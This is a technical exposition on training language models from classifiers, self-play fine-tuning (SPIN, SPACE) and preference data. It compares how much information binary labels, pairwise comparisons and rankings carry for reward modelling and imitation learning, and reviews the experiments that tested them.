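Recovering a distribution from a classifier is an older idea. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) proposed it for models that give each data point a positive number but whose numbers don't add up to one. The total needed to turn these numbers into probabilities often takes too much computation. Maximum likelihood, which is what the imitation loss does, picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It doesn't work without the total, because inflating all the numbers would raise the apparent likelihood without limit.

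Their solution is to mix the data with artificial noise from a known distribution $p_n$ and train a logistic classifier to separate the two. With equal amounts of data and noise, the classifier's log-odds must take the form $\log p_m(y) - \log p_n(y)$, where $p_m$ is the model being fitted. The ideal log-odds are the true log density ratio between data and noise. Since $p_n$ is fixed, the classifier is best when $p_m$ equals the data distribution.

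*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) gives the full theory. With unlimited data, the fitted probabilities add up to one even though the method doesn't force them to. The noise must have nonzero probability wherever the data do, because the classifier learns nothing about a region where it never sees noise.

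Learning through classification gives less accurate estimates than maximum likelihood. If the noise has the same distribution as the data and the model is already normalized, the squared error of the estimates in large samples is $1 + 1/\nu$ times that of maximum likelihood, where $\nu$ is the number of noise samples per data point. The squared error is therefore twice as large for $\nu = 1$ and 1.1 times as large for $\nu = 10$. As $\nu$ grows, the disadvantage vanishes for any noise distribution that has nonzero probability wherever the data does. In practice, noise that looks nothing like the data makes the classification too easy, and the model learns little about the data's structure.

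In large samples, classifying data against noise can match maximum likelihood but not beat it. A language model gains little from the method because its softmax already makes its probabilities add up to one, so it can be trained with maximum likelihood directly.

Noise also carries no information about quality, since anyone can generate it without knowing anything about the task. The equivalence between classifying and copying covers noise but not labelled failures, because a program that has failed its tests does carry information about quality.

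Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, used a copy of the current model as the noise source, renewing the copy after every training step. The expected gradient is then exactly half the maximum-likelihood gradient, so each step is an imitation step, and doubling the learning rate makes up the difference. The classifier's objective stays at $-2\log 2$, the value for pure guessing, because the model and its copy are indistinguishable, so the loss curve doesn't show the model's progress.

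The result depends on which network is learning. In a generative adversarial network, the generator is trained to produce samples that the classifier labels as real data. Goodfellow showed that in the standard adversarial game, no choice of classifier makes the generator's gradient match that of maximum likelihood. Using a different loss for each sample could recover the maximum likelihood gradient, but the estimates would be extremely noisy because an untrained generator almost never produces anything that resembles the data.

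### Training a language model against its own samples

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, applies this idea to language models. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a set of prompts and demonstrations, which are responses to copy. In each iteration, the model writes its own response to every prompt. Training then raises the score of the demonstration above that of the model's response, using the pairwise loss. The score is

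$$r(y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_t$ is a frozen copy from the start of the iteration and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The trained model then supplies the samples for the next iteration.

Swamy and colleagues proved that a simplified version of SPIN makes exactly the same updates as imitation, on average. Their version draws new samples from the current model at every step, so the samples are on-policy. It also replaces the logistic loss with the plain difference between the two scores, which they call a linear link. With $\lambda = 1$, the gradient of the loss is

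$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrations}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y')\right]$$

The frozen copy drops out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. The first term is the imitation gradient. The second is zero:

$$\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y')\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y') = \sum_{y'} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y') = \nabla_\theta \sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y') = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

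Suppose a model has only two possible responses, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A small increase in the logit gap between them raises the log-probability of the common response at a rate of 0.3 and lowers that of the rare one at a rate of 0.7. The average effect over the model's own samples is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$. Swamy and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning in which every response earns the same reward, which produces no expected change in the model. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture.

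The cancellation happens only if training lowers the probability of all the model's samples, correct and incorrect. If a test first removed the correct samples, the sum would cover only the failures and would generally not be zero. Labelled failures can therefore change what the model learns, while unlabelled samples have no effect on average.

The original SPIN also agrees with imitation at one moment, the start of each iteration. The model and its frozen copy are identical then, so every score is zero. The logistic loss has a slope of one half at zero, so the expected gradient is $\lambda/2$ times the imitation gradient. For $\lambda = 1$, the factor is one half, as in Goodfellow's result.

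### Why real self-play training departs from the theorem

Drawing new samples at every step takes a lot of compute. Chen, Deng and colleagues generated 50,000 responses per iteration and trained on them for two epochs. From the second iteration on, they also reused the previous iteration's samples. The samples came from older versions of the model, so the second term of the gradient no longer cancelled.

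With the linear loss, freezing the samples would make the model overshoot the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations contain the common response 80% of the time and the model starts at 70%. Imitation moves the model to 80% and stops. With samples frozen at 70%, the push on the logit gap stays at $0.8 - 0.7 = 0.1$ however far the model has moved, so the model passes 80% and heads towards 100%. Chen, Deng and colleagues rejected the linear loss because it has no lower bound, and instead used the logistic loss, which flattens out as the gap between the scores grows.

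The logistic version does have a sensible stopping point, because its ideal pairwise score is the log density ratio between the demonstrations and the old model. When $\lambda = 1$, adding the old model's log-probability to this score gives the log-probability under the demonstration distribution, by the same arithmetic as in the human-versus-model discriminator. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the ideal update overshoot that distribution within an iteration, and a larger one makes it fall short.

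Another problem appears as the model improves. If the model's sample is identical to the demonstration, the pairwise loss is $\log 2$ whatever the model's weights are, so the pair gives no gradient to improve the model or stop it from drifting. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the instability of SPIN to this problem. In its tests, SPIN's average benchmark score fell after the second iteration. *SPACE* uses the single-label loss instead, which makes its method noise-contrastive estimation with the old model as the noise. When there are equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the combined single-label loss for two identical responses, one labelled real and one synthetic, has its minimum at a score of zero, which keeps the model where it is.

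Both methods have produced gains that the equivalence doesn't predict. SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further epochs of imitation added less than 1%. Wang and colleagues report that SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations outperformed imitation with 200,000. The model's own samples contain no new information about the tasks, so these gains presumably come from how training behaves with limited data, or from what the benchmarks happen to reward.

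A comparison by Guo and colleagues suggests that the gains depend on the starting model. They started from Mistral-7B, a base model that had not been fine-tuned, and trained it with each method on the same demonstrations. Imitation averaged 61.79 on seven benchmarks, and SPIN averaged 57.80. They note that the earlier experiments started from a model already trained by imitation.

Almost all of that gap comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. SPIN scored 23.11 on it and imitation 49.72. On the other six benchmarks, SPIN averaged 63.6 and imitation 63.8, close to the tie that theory predicts. But the comparison isn't a clean test of self-play, because the negative samples didn't come from the model's normal distribution. Guo and colleagues produced them with an added instruction such as "You are an unhelpful assistant".

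Their own method, which scored 62.84, shows one way to make unlabelled samples count. In its basic form, it adds a penalty to the imitation loss:

$$\tau \log \sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y')^{1/\tau}$$

The sum runs over all possible texts. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the probabilities add up to one, so the penalty is zero and only imitation is left. When $\tau$ is below 1, the penalty is strongest on the responses to which the model already gives the highest probability, whether or not they are wrong.

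Later theory describes self-play methods by the distance they minimize between the model and the demonstrations. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links logistic SPIN to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and a linear version with bounded scores to total variation distance. *IRIS* (2026) links the noise-contrastive variants to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. All these distances are zero only when the model matches the demonstrations exactly, so the choice of distance matters when the model can't match them.

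No real model matches the distribution of its training data exactly. Imitation minimizes the forward KL divergence, which penalizes a model for missing anything in the data and so makes it spread its probability widely. The reverse divergence favours concentrating probability on a few likely responses. Xiao and colleagues argue that imitation and reinforcement learning from human feedback should in theory reach the same optimum, but only with full data coverage and unlimited computation.

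Even perfect self-play would only reproduce the demonstrations, which Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge limits the model's performance. Li and colleagues add that some demonstrations are no better than the model's own responses, or are partly worse. Self-play still treats these demonstrations as better because it labels responses by where they came from. Labeling them by whether they are correct would avoid this mistake.

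## What binary labels and rankings each tell a model

In the 2021 experiment, training on bad responses as well as good ones helped a lot with ranked data but hardly at all with binary data. A complete ranking of several responses carries more information than good-or-bad labels on them, which may explain the difference. But many preference datasets consist of separate pairs, which carry less information than labels on the same responses would.

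### How many bits a judgment carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A good-or-bad label carries at most 1 bit, and so does a comparison of two responses. Labeling both responses in a pair can therefore provide up to 2 bits, while comparing them provides at most 1.

A complete ranking can carry more information than binary labels once there are at least four responses. Eight responses can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, so a ranking of them carries up to $\log_2 40{,}320 = 15.3$ bits, while eight binary labels carry at most 8. The ranking determines which response wins in each of the 28 pairs, but it carries fewer than 28 bits because many of these results follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, then A must beat C.

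| What a judge reports about eight responses | Maximum bits |
|---|---|
| The single best one | 3.0 |
| The winner in each of four separate pairs | 4.0 |
| The best one and the worst one | 5.8 |
| A good-or-bad label for each | 8.0 |
| The complete order | 15.3 |

Developers often keep less than the complete order. Many academic studies score several responses and keep only the highest and the lowest. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that OpenAI collected rankings for its InstructGPT models and split them into all possible pairs, which preserves the order.

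Human preference datasets are also sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast them with a public leaderboard of 130 chatbots that averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate scores would take at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. A reward model can work with fewer because it learns which features of a text predict that people will prefer it, and uses those features to score responses that nobody has compared.

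These figures are maximums. When 95% of responses pass, a label is easy to predict and carries only 0.29 bits, so eight labels carry 2.3 bits. Comparisons of two samples from one generator don't lose information this way as the generator improves, because either sample is equally likely to win. But if a judge picks the wrong response at random 10% of the time, a comparison carries only 0.53 bits about which one is better.

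The facts about quality that each kind of judgment leaves out matter more for training than the number of bits it carries, because a bit count doesn't measure usefulness. For example, a label recording whether a response has an even number of words carries up to 1 bit, the same as a label recording whether the response is good.

### What labels lose

Binary labels show which of two responses is better only if one is labeled good and the other bad, so they don't order responses with the same label. If four of eight responses are good, the labels order 4 × 4 = 16 of the 28 pairs. If seven are good, they order 7 pairs, and if all eight are good, they order none.

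When programs either pass their tests or fail them, there may be no ranking among the passing ones for a binary label to lose. But two good summaries usually differ in quality, and a system that selects the best of many samples has to choose among the good ones. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) argues that ratings in general cost less than comparisons and quickly give rough information, but fail to separate the top items because they measure every item against the same reference point. Comparisons between top items are therefore worth their higher cost.

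To see how large the effect can be, suppose annotators label a response good with probability $\sigma(r)$, where $r$ is its true score, and that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. Responses with scores of 4 and 5 then receive the label "good" 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. Identifying the better one with 95% probability takes roughly 1,000 independent labels, but only about ten direct comparisons, because the better response wins 73% of them. For scores of −0.5 and 0.5, which lie on either side of the standard, about 40 labels would be enough.

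### What comparisons lose

The pairwise loss does not depend on the absolute level of the scores, as the first worked example showed. Binary labels do give information about that level, because they show how many of the eight responses are good.

A single comparison also omits how much better the winner is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and the other improves the style of two answers, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable. The paper proves that no training algorithm that uses only comparisons can always select the model a developer would prefer. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often training goes wrong in practice.

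Rankings don't record how much better one response is than another, so the Bradley-Terry model tries to estimate this from how often one beats the other. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, nearly everyone would prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The model would give both improvements about the same size. Most datasets also compare each pair of responses only once, so there is no frequency to measure.

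Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response, which added roughly 6–10% to the time per judgment. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. Some improvement was expected, since only the first model had trained on amounts, but the result still suggests that the choices were a poor guide to the strength of people's preferences.

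Good-or-bad labels don't generally measure the strength of preferences either. The exception is a task where every correct answer is worth the same and every incorrect one is worth nothing. In such a task, each label gives the full value of its response, so a developer can add the labels up across prompts.

### Why copying the winners works badly

Any method that learns from this data is affected by the lack of order in binary labels and of absolute quality in rankings. Imitation learning has a further problem with ranked data, as an idealised calculation shows.

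Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a generator writes response $y$. Draw two responses independently and let a judge who never errs keep the better one. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the generator's responses that are worse than $y$, so that $F$ is 0.5 for a response of median quality and close to 1 for the best. Response $y$ wins if it comes first and the second response is worse, or the other way round. The distributions of winners and losers are therefore

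$$p_{\text{win}}(y) = 2\,p(y)\,F(y), \qquad p_{\text{lose}}(y) = 2\,p(y)\,\bigl(1-F(y)\bigr)$$

These formulas assume that there are no ties and that the generator almost never writes the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact version for a finite set of responses. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that the factor $2F$ becomes $nF^{n-1}$ for the best of $n$ samples.

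A perfect imitator of the winners ranks responses by

$$\log p_{\text{win}}(y) = \log 2 + \log p(y) + \log F(y)$$

Quality enters only through $\log F$. Going from a median response to the best one adds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Replacing a single token of probability 1 with one of probability 0.5 lowers the log-probability by the same amount. Over a whole paragraph, differences in how common the phrasing is can easily add up to many times that. Averaging over tokens doesn't help when two responses have the same length, because it shrinks both terms equally.

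A classifier trained to separate winners from losers learns their log density ratio, $\log \frac{F}{1-F}$. The generator's probability $p$ cancels, so phrasing matters only as far as it affects quality. A model trained with the pairwise loss can also ignore $p$, because the judge's choice depends only on quality.

| Share of responses that are worse | Quality term for an imitator, $\log F$ | Classifier's score, $\log \frac{F}{1-F}$ |
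|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 99% | −0.01 | 4.60 |

Copying winners teaches a model to avoid the worst responses, but it barely separates good ones from excellent ones. Suppose one summary is better than 90% of the generator's output, and another is only average but ten times as probable. The imitator scores the average summary 1.71 nats higher, while the classifier scores the better one 2.20 nats higher.

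With strict right-or-wrong labels, a perfect imitator gives every incorrect response zero probability, so no advantage in phrasing can make up for being wrong. The imitator therefore loses far less on this kind of data than on ranked data. Even if the labels were wrong 5% of the time in both directions, correctness would still be worth $\log 19$, or 2.94 nats, more than four times the gap between a median winner and the best.

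The calculation is simpler than any real experiment. Real imitators move only part of the way towards their target, and real pairs often come from several sources. Judges also make errors, and Sun and colleagues assume, based on psychological research, that they make more when two responses are close in quality. With random errors in 20% of comparisons, the step from median to best adds only 0.47 nats to the imitator's score. The classifier's score for the best response also falls, from infinity to 1.39, but $p$ still cancels.

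### What copying and selecting can each achieve

The winners are also a poor target for a generator to imitate. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of $n$ samples beats a fresh sample from the same generator at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is two thirds for pairs. They also prove that the KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ distribution from the original is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For pairs this limit is 0.19 nats for an entire response, so a model that copied the winners perfectly would hardly change. If 10% of responses were correct, copying only those would move the model by 2.30 nats.

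If response quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average response scores 0.5 and the winners of random pairs average 2/3. A model that copied those winners perfectly would also average 2/3. If a perfect ranker picked the best of every 100 samples, its picks would average 0.99.

The ranker uses 100 samples for each answer and the imitator only one, so the ranker has an advantage in computing power as well as in training. An imitator could reach the same 0.99 by copying only the best response in every 100. But 128,000 responses would then supply only 1,280 examples, compared with 64,000 if it copied the better response in each pair. Askell and colleagues gave this tradeoff between the amount and the quality of data as their explanation.

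This gap does not appear on a right-or-wrong task with a 10% pass rate. A perfect imitator of the correct responses is always right, and a perfect ranker choosing from 100 samples is right 99.997% of the time.

### Noisy judges

People may be worse at supplying information in a format that could, in principle, carry more of it. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) begins with an argument for numeric scores. Anyone can turn scores into a ranking, and processing data can't add information, so scores should be at least as useful as comparisons. The argument assumes that people compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

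They tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of seven experiments, 100 workers either gave numbers or compared pairs. The tasks included judging the area of circles, people's ages and the pitch of piano notes. The fuller version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reports that direct comparisons were faster in all seven experiments and had a lower error rate than comparisons derived from scores in six. For circles, direct comparisons had an error rate of 6% and a median time of 98 seconds, compared with 17% and 181 seconds for scores. The exception on error rate was rating advertising taglines, where "error" meant disagreement between workers, at 44% for comparisons and 42% for scores.

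A less accurate judgment can be more useful, since a score from 0 to 100 can give several bits of information and a comparison gives only one. To weigh accuracy against information, the researchers used a model much like Bradley-Terry but with Gaussian noise. For $d$ items and $n$ judgments, the squared error per item shrinks in proportion to $d/n$ for both comparisons and scores once $n$ is large, so collecting more data doesn't change which method is better. That depends on how noisy each judgment is and how widely the items vary in quality.

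The theory doesn't show when comparing becomes better. In the 2014 version, the upper and lower bounds on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known and measuring the noise.

Like people, language models seem to judge less reliably when they score items separately than when they compare them. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the correlation between two AI judges was 0.71 when they compared candidate responses directly and 0.36 when they scored them separately. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven calls per candidate with scoring and 1.6 with comparisons. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found a smaller advantage for comparisons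 on emotional ratings of news. A scale built from five AI judges' comparisons agreed with people 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did.

All these experiments used scores with many levels. Deciding whether something is good or bad may be easier than choosing a number, so the results don't carry over directly to binary labels.

### Judges with different standards

Annotators can also disagree about how good a response must be to be approved. Suppose a lenient annotator approves any response above 0.3 in quality and a strict one approves only those above 0.7. The lenient annotator would approve a response of quality 0.5, while the strict one would reject a better response of quality 0.6.

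Comparisons avoid this. If annotator $j$ has the standard $b_j$ and judges responses by $r - b_j$, then in a comparison

$$(r_1 - b_j) - (r_2 - b_j) = r_1 - r_2$$

so the standard drops out. The cancellation that hides the absolute level of quality from a reward model also protects the model from annotators who disagree about that level.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a more general kind of bias, in which raters preserve the order of the options on average but distort the distances between them. In one example, raters report the square of the true quality, which squeezes poor options together. With such biased ratings, the loss from choosing a worse option can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings, so halving the loss can take 16 times as much data. With unbiased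 comparisons, the loss shrinks about as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about four times as much.

Much of that advantage comes from assuming that comparisons are free of the bias. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both methods in a simple case with two options, comparisons had no provable advantage, and ratings needed fewer samples when the noise was moderate. The earlier example with scores of 4 and 5 depends on a similar assumption. If annotators found it as hard to distinguish two excellent responses side by side as separately, ten comparisons would not be enough.

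Scores can also be informative when reviewers have inconsistent standards. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two reviewers who are randomly assigned one item each to score. Their scales may be distorted in any way that preserves order. Rankings are useless here because no reviewer sees both items. But a rule that usually picks the item with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is wide, is always more likely to be right than a coin flip. This works because if one assignment of reviewers puts the worse item ahead, swapping the reviewers puts the better item ahead by a wider margin. The advantage can be tiny, and with good-or-bad labels it can vanish, as it does for the lenient and strict annotators above.

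Varying standards also affect imitation learning. Suppose each label comes from a different annotator, and the annotators' standards have the same distribution as the quality of the generator's responses. Response $y$ then earns the label "good" with probability $F(y)$, the chance that it exceeds a randomly chosen standard. The approved responses have the distribution $2\,p(y)\,F(y)$, which is also the distribution of winners in random pairs, so an imitator has the same trouble with these labels as with ranked data.

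Copying therefore benefits more from a fixed standard than from having only two labels. A reliable test suite holds every program for a given task to the same standard. Users who click "thumbs up" apply different standards, although these probably vary less than this calculation assumes. Even so, copying approved responses should fall further behind a reward model on thumbs-up data than on tested code, though both kinds of label are binary.

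## Reward models trained on the same data with binary and ranked labels

The 2021 experiment changed the task along with the label, so its binary and ranked results come from different texts. Several later experiments kept the prompts and responses fixed and changed only the label or the loss. They compared reward models with one another, not with imitation learning. Most of the differences were a few percentage points, sometimes favouring ranked labels and sometimes binary ones.

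### Turning comparisons into separate labels

When a chatbot user clicks a thumbs-up or a heart, they rate one response without comparing it to another. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model trained on such feedback could still rank several responses to one prompt. They ran the test at Meta on Anthropic's public Helpful dataset, in which people had chosen the better of two responses. They kept one response at random from each pair and labelled it 1 if it had been chosen and 0 if it had not.

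The experiment compared three reward models. The first was trained on the full pairs with the pairwise loss, the second on the full pairs with the single-label loss, and the third on the leftover single responses with the single-label loss. The first model, which followed the standard method, was the most accurate on held-out pairs. The third was 3% less accurate, but the gap shrank with more training samples and became marginal above 100,000.

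Part of that 3% may have a cause other than the loss, because the third model was trained on only half the responses and its labels were less informative. Even with a perfect judge, learning that a response beat another that isn't shown gives on average 0.28 bits about where it ranks among the generator's outputs, whereas a full comparison gives 1 bit about the order of the pair. The narrowing gap is consistent with the theory, which predicts that both losses lead to the same ranking with unlimited data.

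The experiment did not test the concern that motivated it. Han and colleagues had worried that users might be reacting to their own prompts or to earlier turns of the conversation, which would mislead a classifier. But they kept the winner or the loser of each pair at random, so a classifier could not predict the label from the prompt. Meta's users, by contrast, gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often in emotional conversations or to say goodbye. A classifier can lower its loss on such data by recognising affectionate conversations, which doesn't help it rank responses to the same prompt. The pairwise loss avoids this problem because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

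Meta also trained a reward model on a million real messages. It scored a message with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time, perhaps partly by recognising the conversation. But it had also learned something about responses. When Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when they tried those versions. The model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, probably because users mostly give hearts for tone.

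A reward model used for selection only has to put responses in the right order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, an earlier version of their paper on sparse comparisons, call this property order consistency. A learned score $\hat r$ has it if, for any two prompt-response pairs of different true quality $r$,

$$\bigl(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\bigr)\bigl(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\bigr) > 0$$

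$\hat r$ must be a strictly increasing function of $r$, so best-of-n selection picks the same response with either score. The Bradley-Terry model is also meant to predict how often each response would win, which requires extra assumptions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a more general probabilistic model.

As an alternative, Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that treats the winner and loser of each comparison as separate examples and uses the log-odds of winning as the score. They justify it by showing that the chance of misordering two responses is at most the sum of the chances of misclassifying each one. This bound is too loose to explain much. Even with a perfect judge, an ideal classifier would mislabel a quarter of responses, because a response near the median wins only about half its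 comparisons. The bound would then allow an error rate of 50%, no better than guessing, although the classifier's log-odds would put every pair in the right order. A better justification is that a response's chance of winning rises with its quality.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. They used an existing reward model in place of annotators, which let them control how many labels were wrong, and also used such a model to grade the results. To build their own reward models, they converted each response into a fixed list of numbers and trained a small neural network to turn the list into a score. For the classifiers they also tried decision trees, which don't work with the pairwise loss. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 responses.

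The classifiers generally picked better responses. When the team varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, the pairwise loss did better only when fewer than 10% were wrong. At a fixed annotator quality, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. More than 10% of human preference labels are usually wrong, so these results would favour classifiers in practice.

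Han and colleagues found the opposite on human labels, where their pairwise model beat even the classifier trained on full pairs. Small networks with fixed inputs may react to noise differently from a fine-tuned language model. Neither study suggests that a reward model's quality comes from the pairwise loss. The 2021 reward model beat imitation by a wide margin on summaries, and a classifier trained on the same winners and losers as separate examples would probably have kept most of that advantage.

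Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotator compare responses to different prompts. The resulting reward models selected better responses, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the annotator makes fewer mistakes when comparing them. But a person might struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a good poem, even though a reward model can score both.

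### Collecting richer judgments on the same responses

In both of those studies, a "good" response was one that had been preferred to another, so the label still came from a comparison. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better one and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After removing cases where annotators disagreed too much, the Nvidia team had 7,118 pairs.

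They trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One learned to predict the helpfulness rating by minimizing the squared error. Another used the ordinary pairwise loss, which ignores the strength of the preference. A third multiplied the pairwise loss by the strength $m$, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = m \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

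The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that each involve picking the better of two responses. The table omits the easier chat category, where all the models scored 97% to 98%.

| Training label | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preference without strength | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
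| Preference with strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Rating first, then preference with strength | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotation. Their results support this: ratings and preferences with strength differed by only 0.3 points overall, and leaving out the strength lowered the score by another 1.2 points, to 91.5. The way they used the strength also mattered, since the score stayed at 91.5 when they instead required the better response to lead by a margin of $m$.

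The model trained without preference strength was the best of the four on mathematics and code, where one response is correct and the other is not. It was the worst on safety, where the choice is also between two options, refusing a request or complying with it. The results therefore don't consistently support the idea that preference strength helps only when quality varies by degree. Some of these differences may also be noise from individual training runs.

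Ratings and preferences seem to carry different information. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. A good-or-bad label would produce more ties than a five-point scale and hide more of these preferences. The difference between ratings and preferences may be why training on ratings first and preferences second gave the best result. Then extrapolating the change in the weights raised the score to 94.1.

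The comparison still does not quite test binary against ranked labels, because the ratings had five levels and the team did not train a version with them reduced to good and bad. Annotators also saw both responses when rating each one, so the ratings may already reflect a comparison.

Tang and Feng tested what a ranking adds beyond a single pair. A reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and they trained generators on different parts of the resulting ranking. They modeled the better of two responses as winning with a fixed probability, however much better it is. They then measured how often another language model picked the generators' answers over reference answers on two benchmarks.

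| Feedback on each prompt | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | With correction for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Best of three | 50.5 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| Best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Top two of five, in order | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| Top three of five, in order | 52.6 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| Top four of five, in order | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

Training on the top two of five responses scored 4.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training on a single pair, or 2.6 points higher after correcting for answer length. Training on the order of the top four, which determines the full ranking, did no better than training on the top two. The standard error on the uncorrected win rates is about 1.7 points, so the exact order of these results is uncertain. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places in a ranking are harder to judge and add noise.

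They also found that splitting a ranking into all the pairs it implies, the obvious way to use it, can give worse results than training on single pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the pairwise loss to the generator's own probabilities. DPO on all the pairs from the top-two ranking had a 52.0% win rate against the preferred responses in another dataset, compared with 62.4% for DPO on single pairs. These experiments trained generators, and a separate reward model might make better use of the extra pairs.

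### When binary labels transferred better

The 2021 paper also contains an experiment in which binary labels did better than ranked ones. Human feedback is expensive, so Askell and colleagues tried to reduce how much a reward model needs by adding a stage of preference model pretraining. Between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, the model learned from millions of public judgments:

- 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, scored mainly by votes
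- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads, also compared by votes
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism

Each dataset came in two versions. In the ranked version, the model learned to score the better text $A$ above the worse text $B$. The binary version replaced each ranked pair with two pairs, made by putting the word GOOD or BAD in front of each text. The model learned to score "GOOD: $A$" above "BAD: $A$", and "BAD: $B$" above "GOOD: $B$", so it did not compare $A$ with $B$ directly.

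Although this method uses the pairwise loss, it is really a single-label classifier. Let $s(y)$ be the score of a text with GOOD in front minus its score with BAD in front. The losses for the two new pairs add up to

$$\log\left(1+e^{-s(A)}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{\,s(B)}\right)$$

which is the single-label loss for a good response $A$ and a bad response $B$. Binarization is thus the same change that Han and colleagues and Sun and colleagues later tested, but here it applies only to a preparatory stage.

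After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the models on small samples from Learn to Summarize, HellaSwag and ETHICS. The models with binary pretraining were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than those with ranked pretraining when fine-tuned on 500 pairs, and 2 points more accurate with 5,000 pairs. Results varied considerably between datasets. The binary versions of the data also contained twice as many pairs, so a single pass, the team's normal practice, would have given those models twice as many updates.

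The result surprised some of the researchers. Their explanation is that a model can learn too much about the wrong standard from rankings. An order learned from Stack Exchange votes may conflict with the order people want for summaries, and the model must then unlearn it. Binary pretraining leaves the model with less rigid scores.

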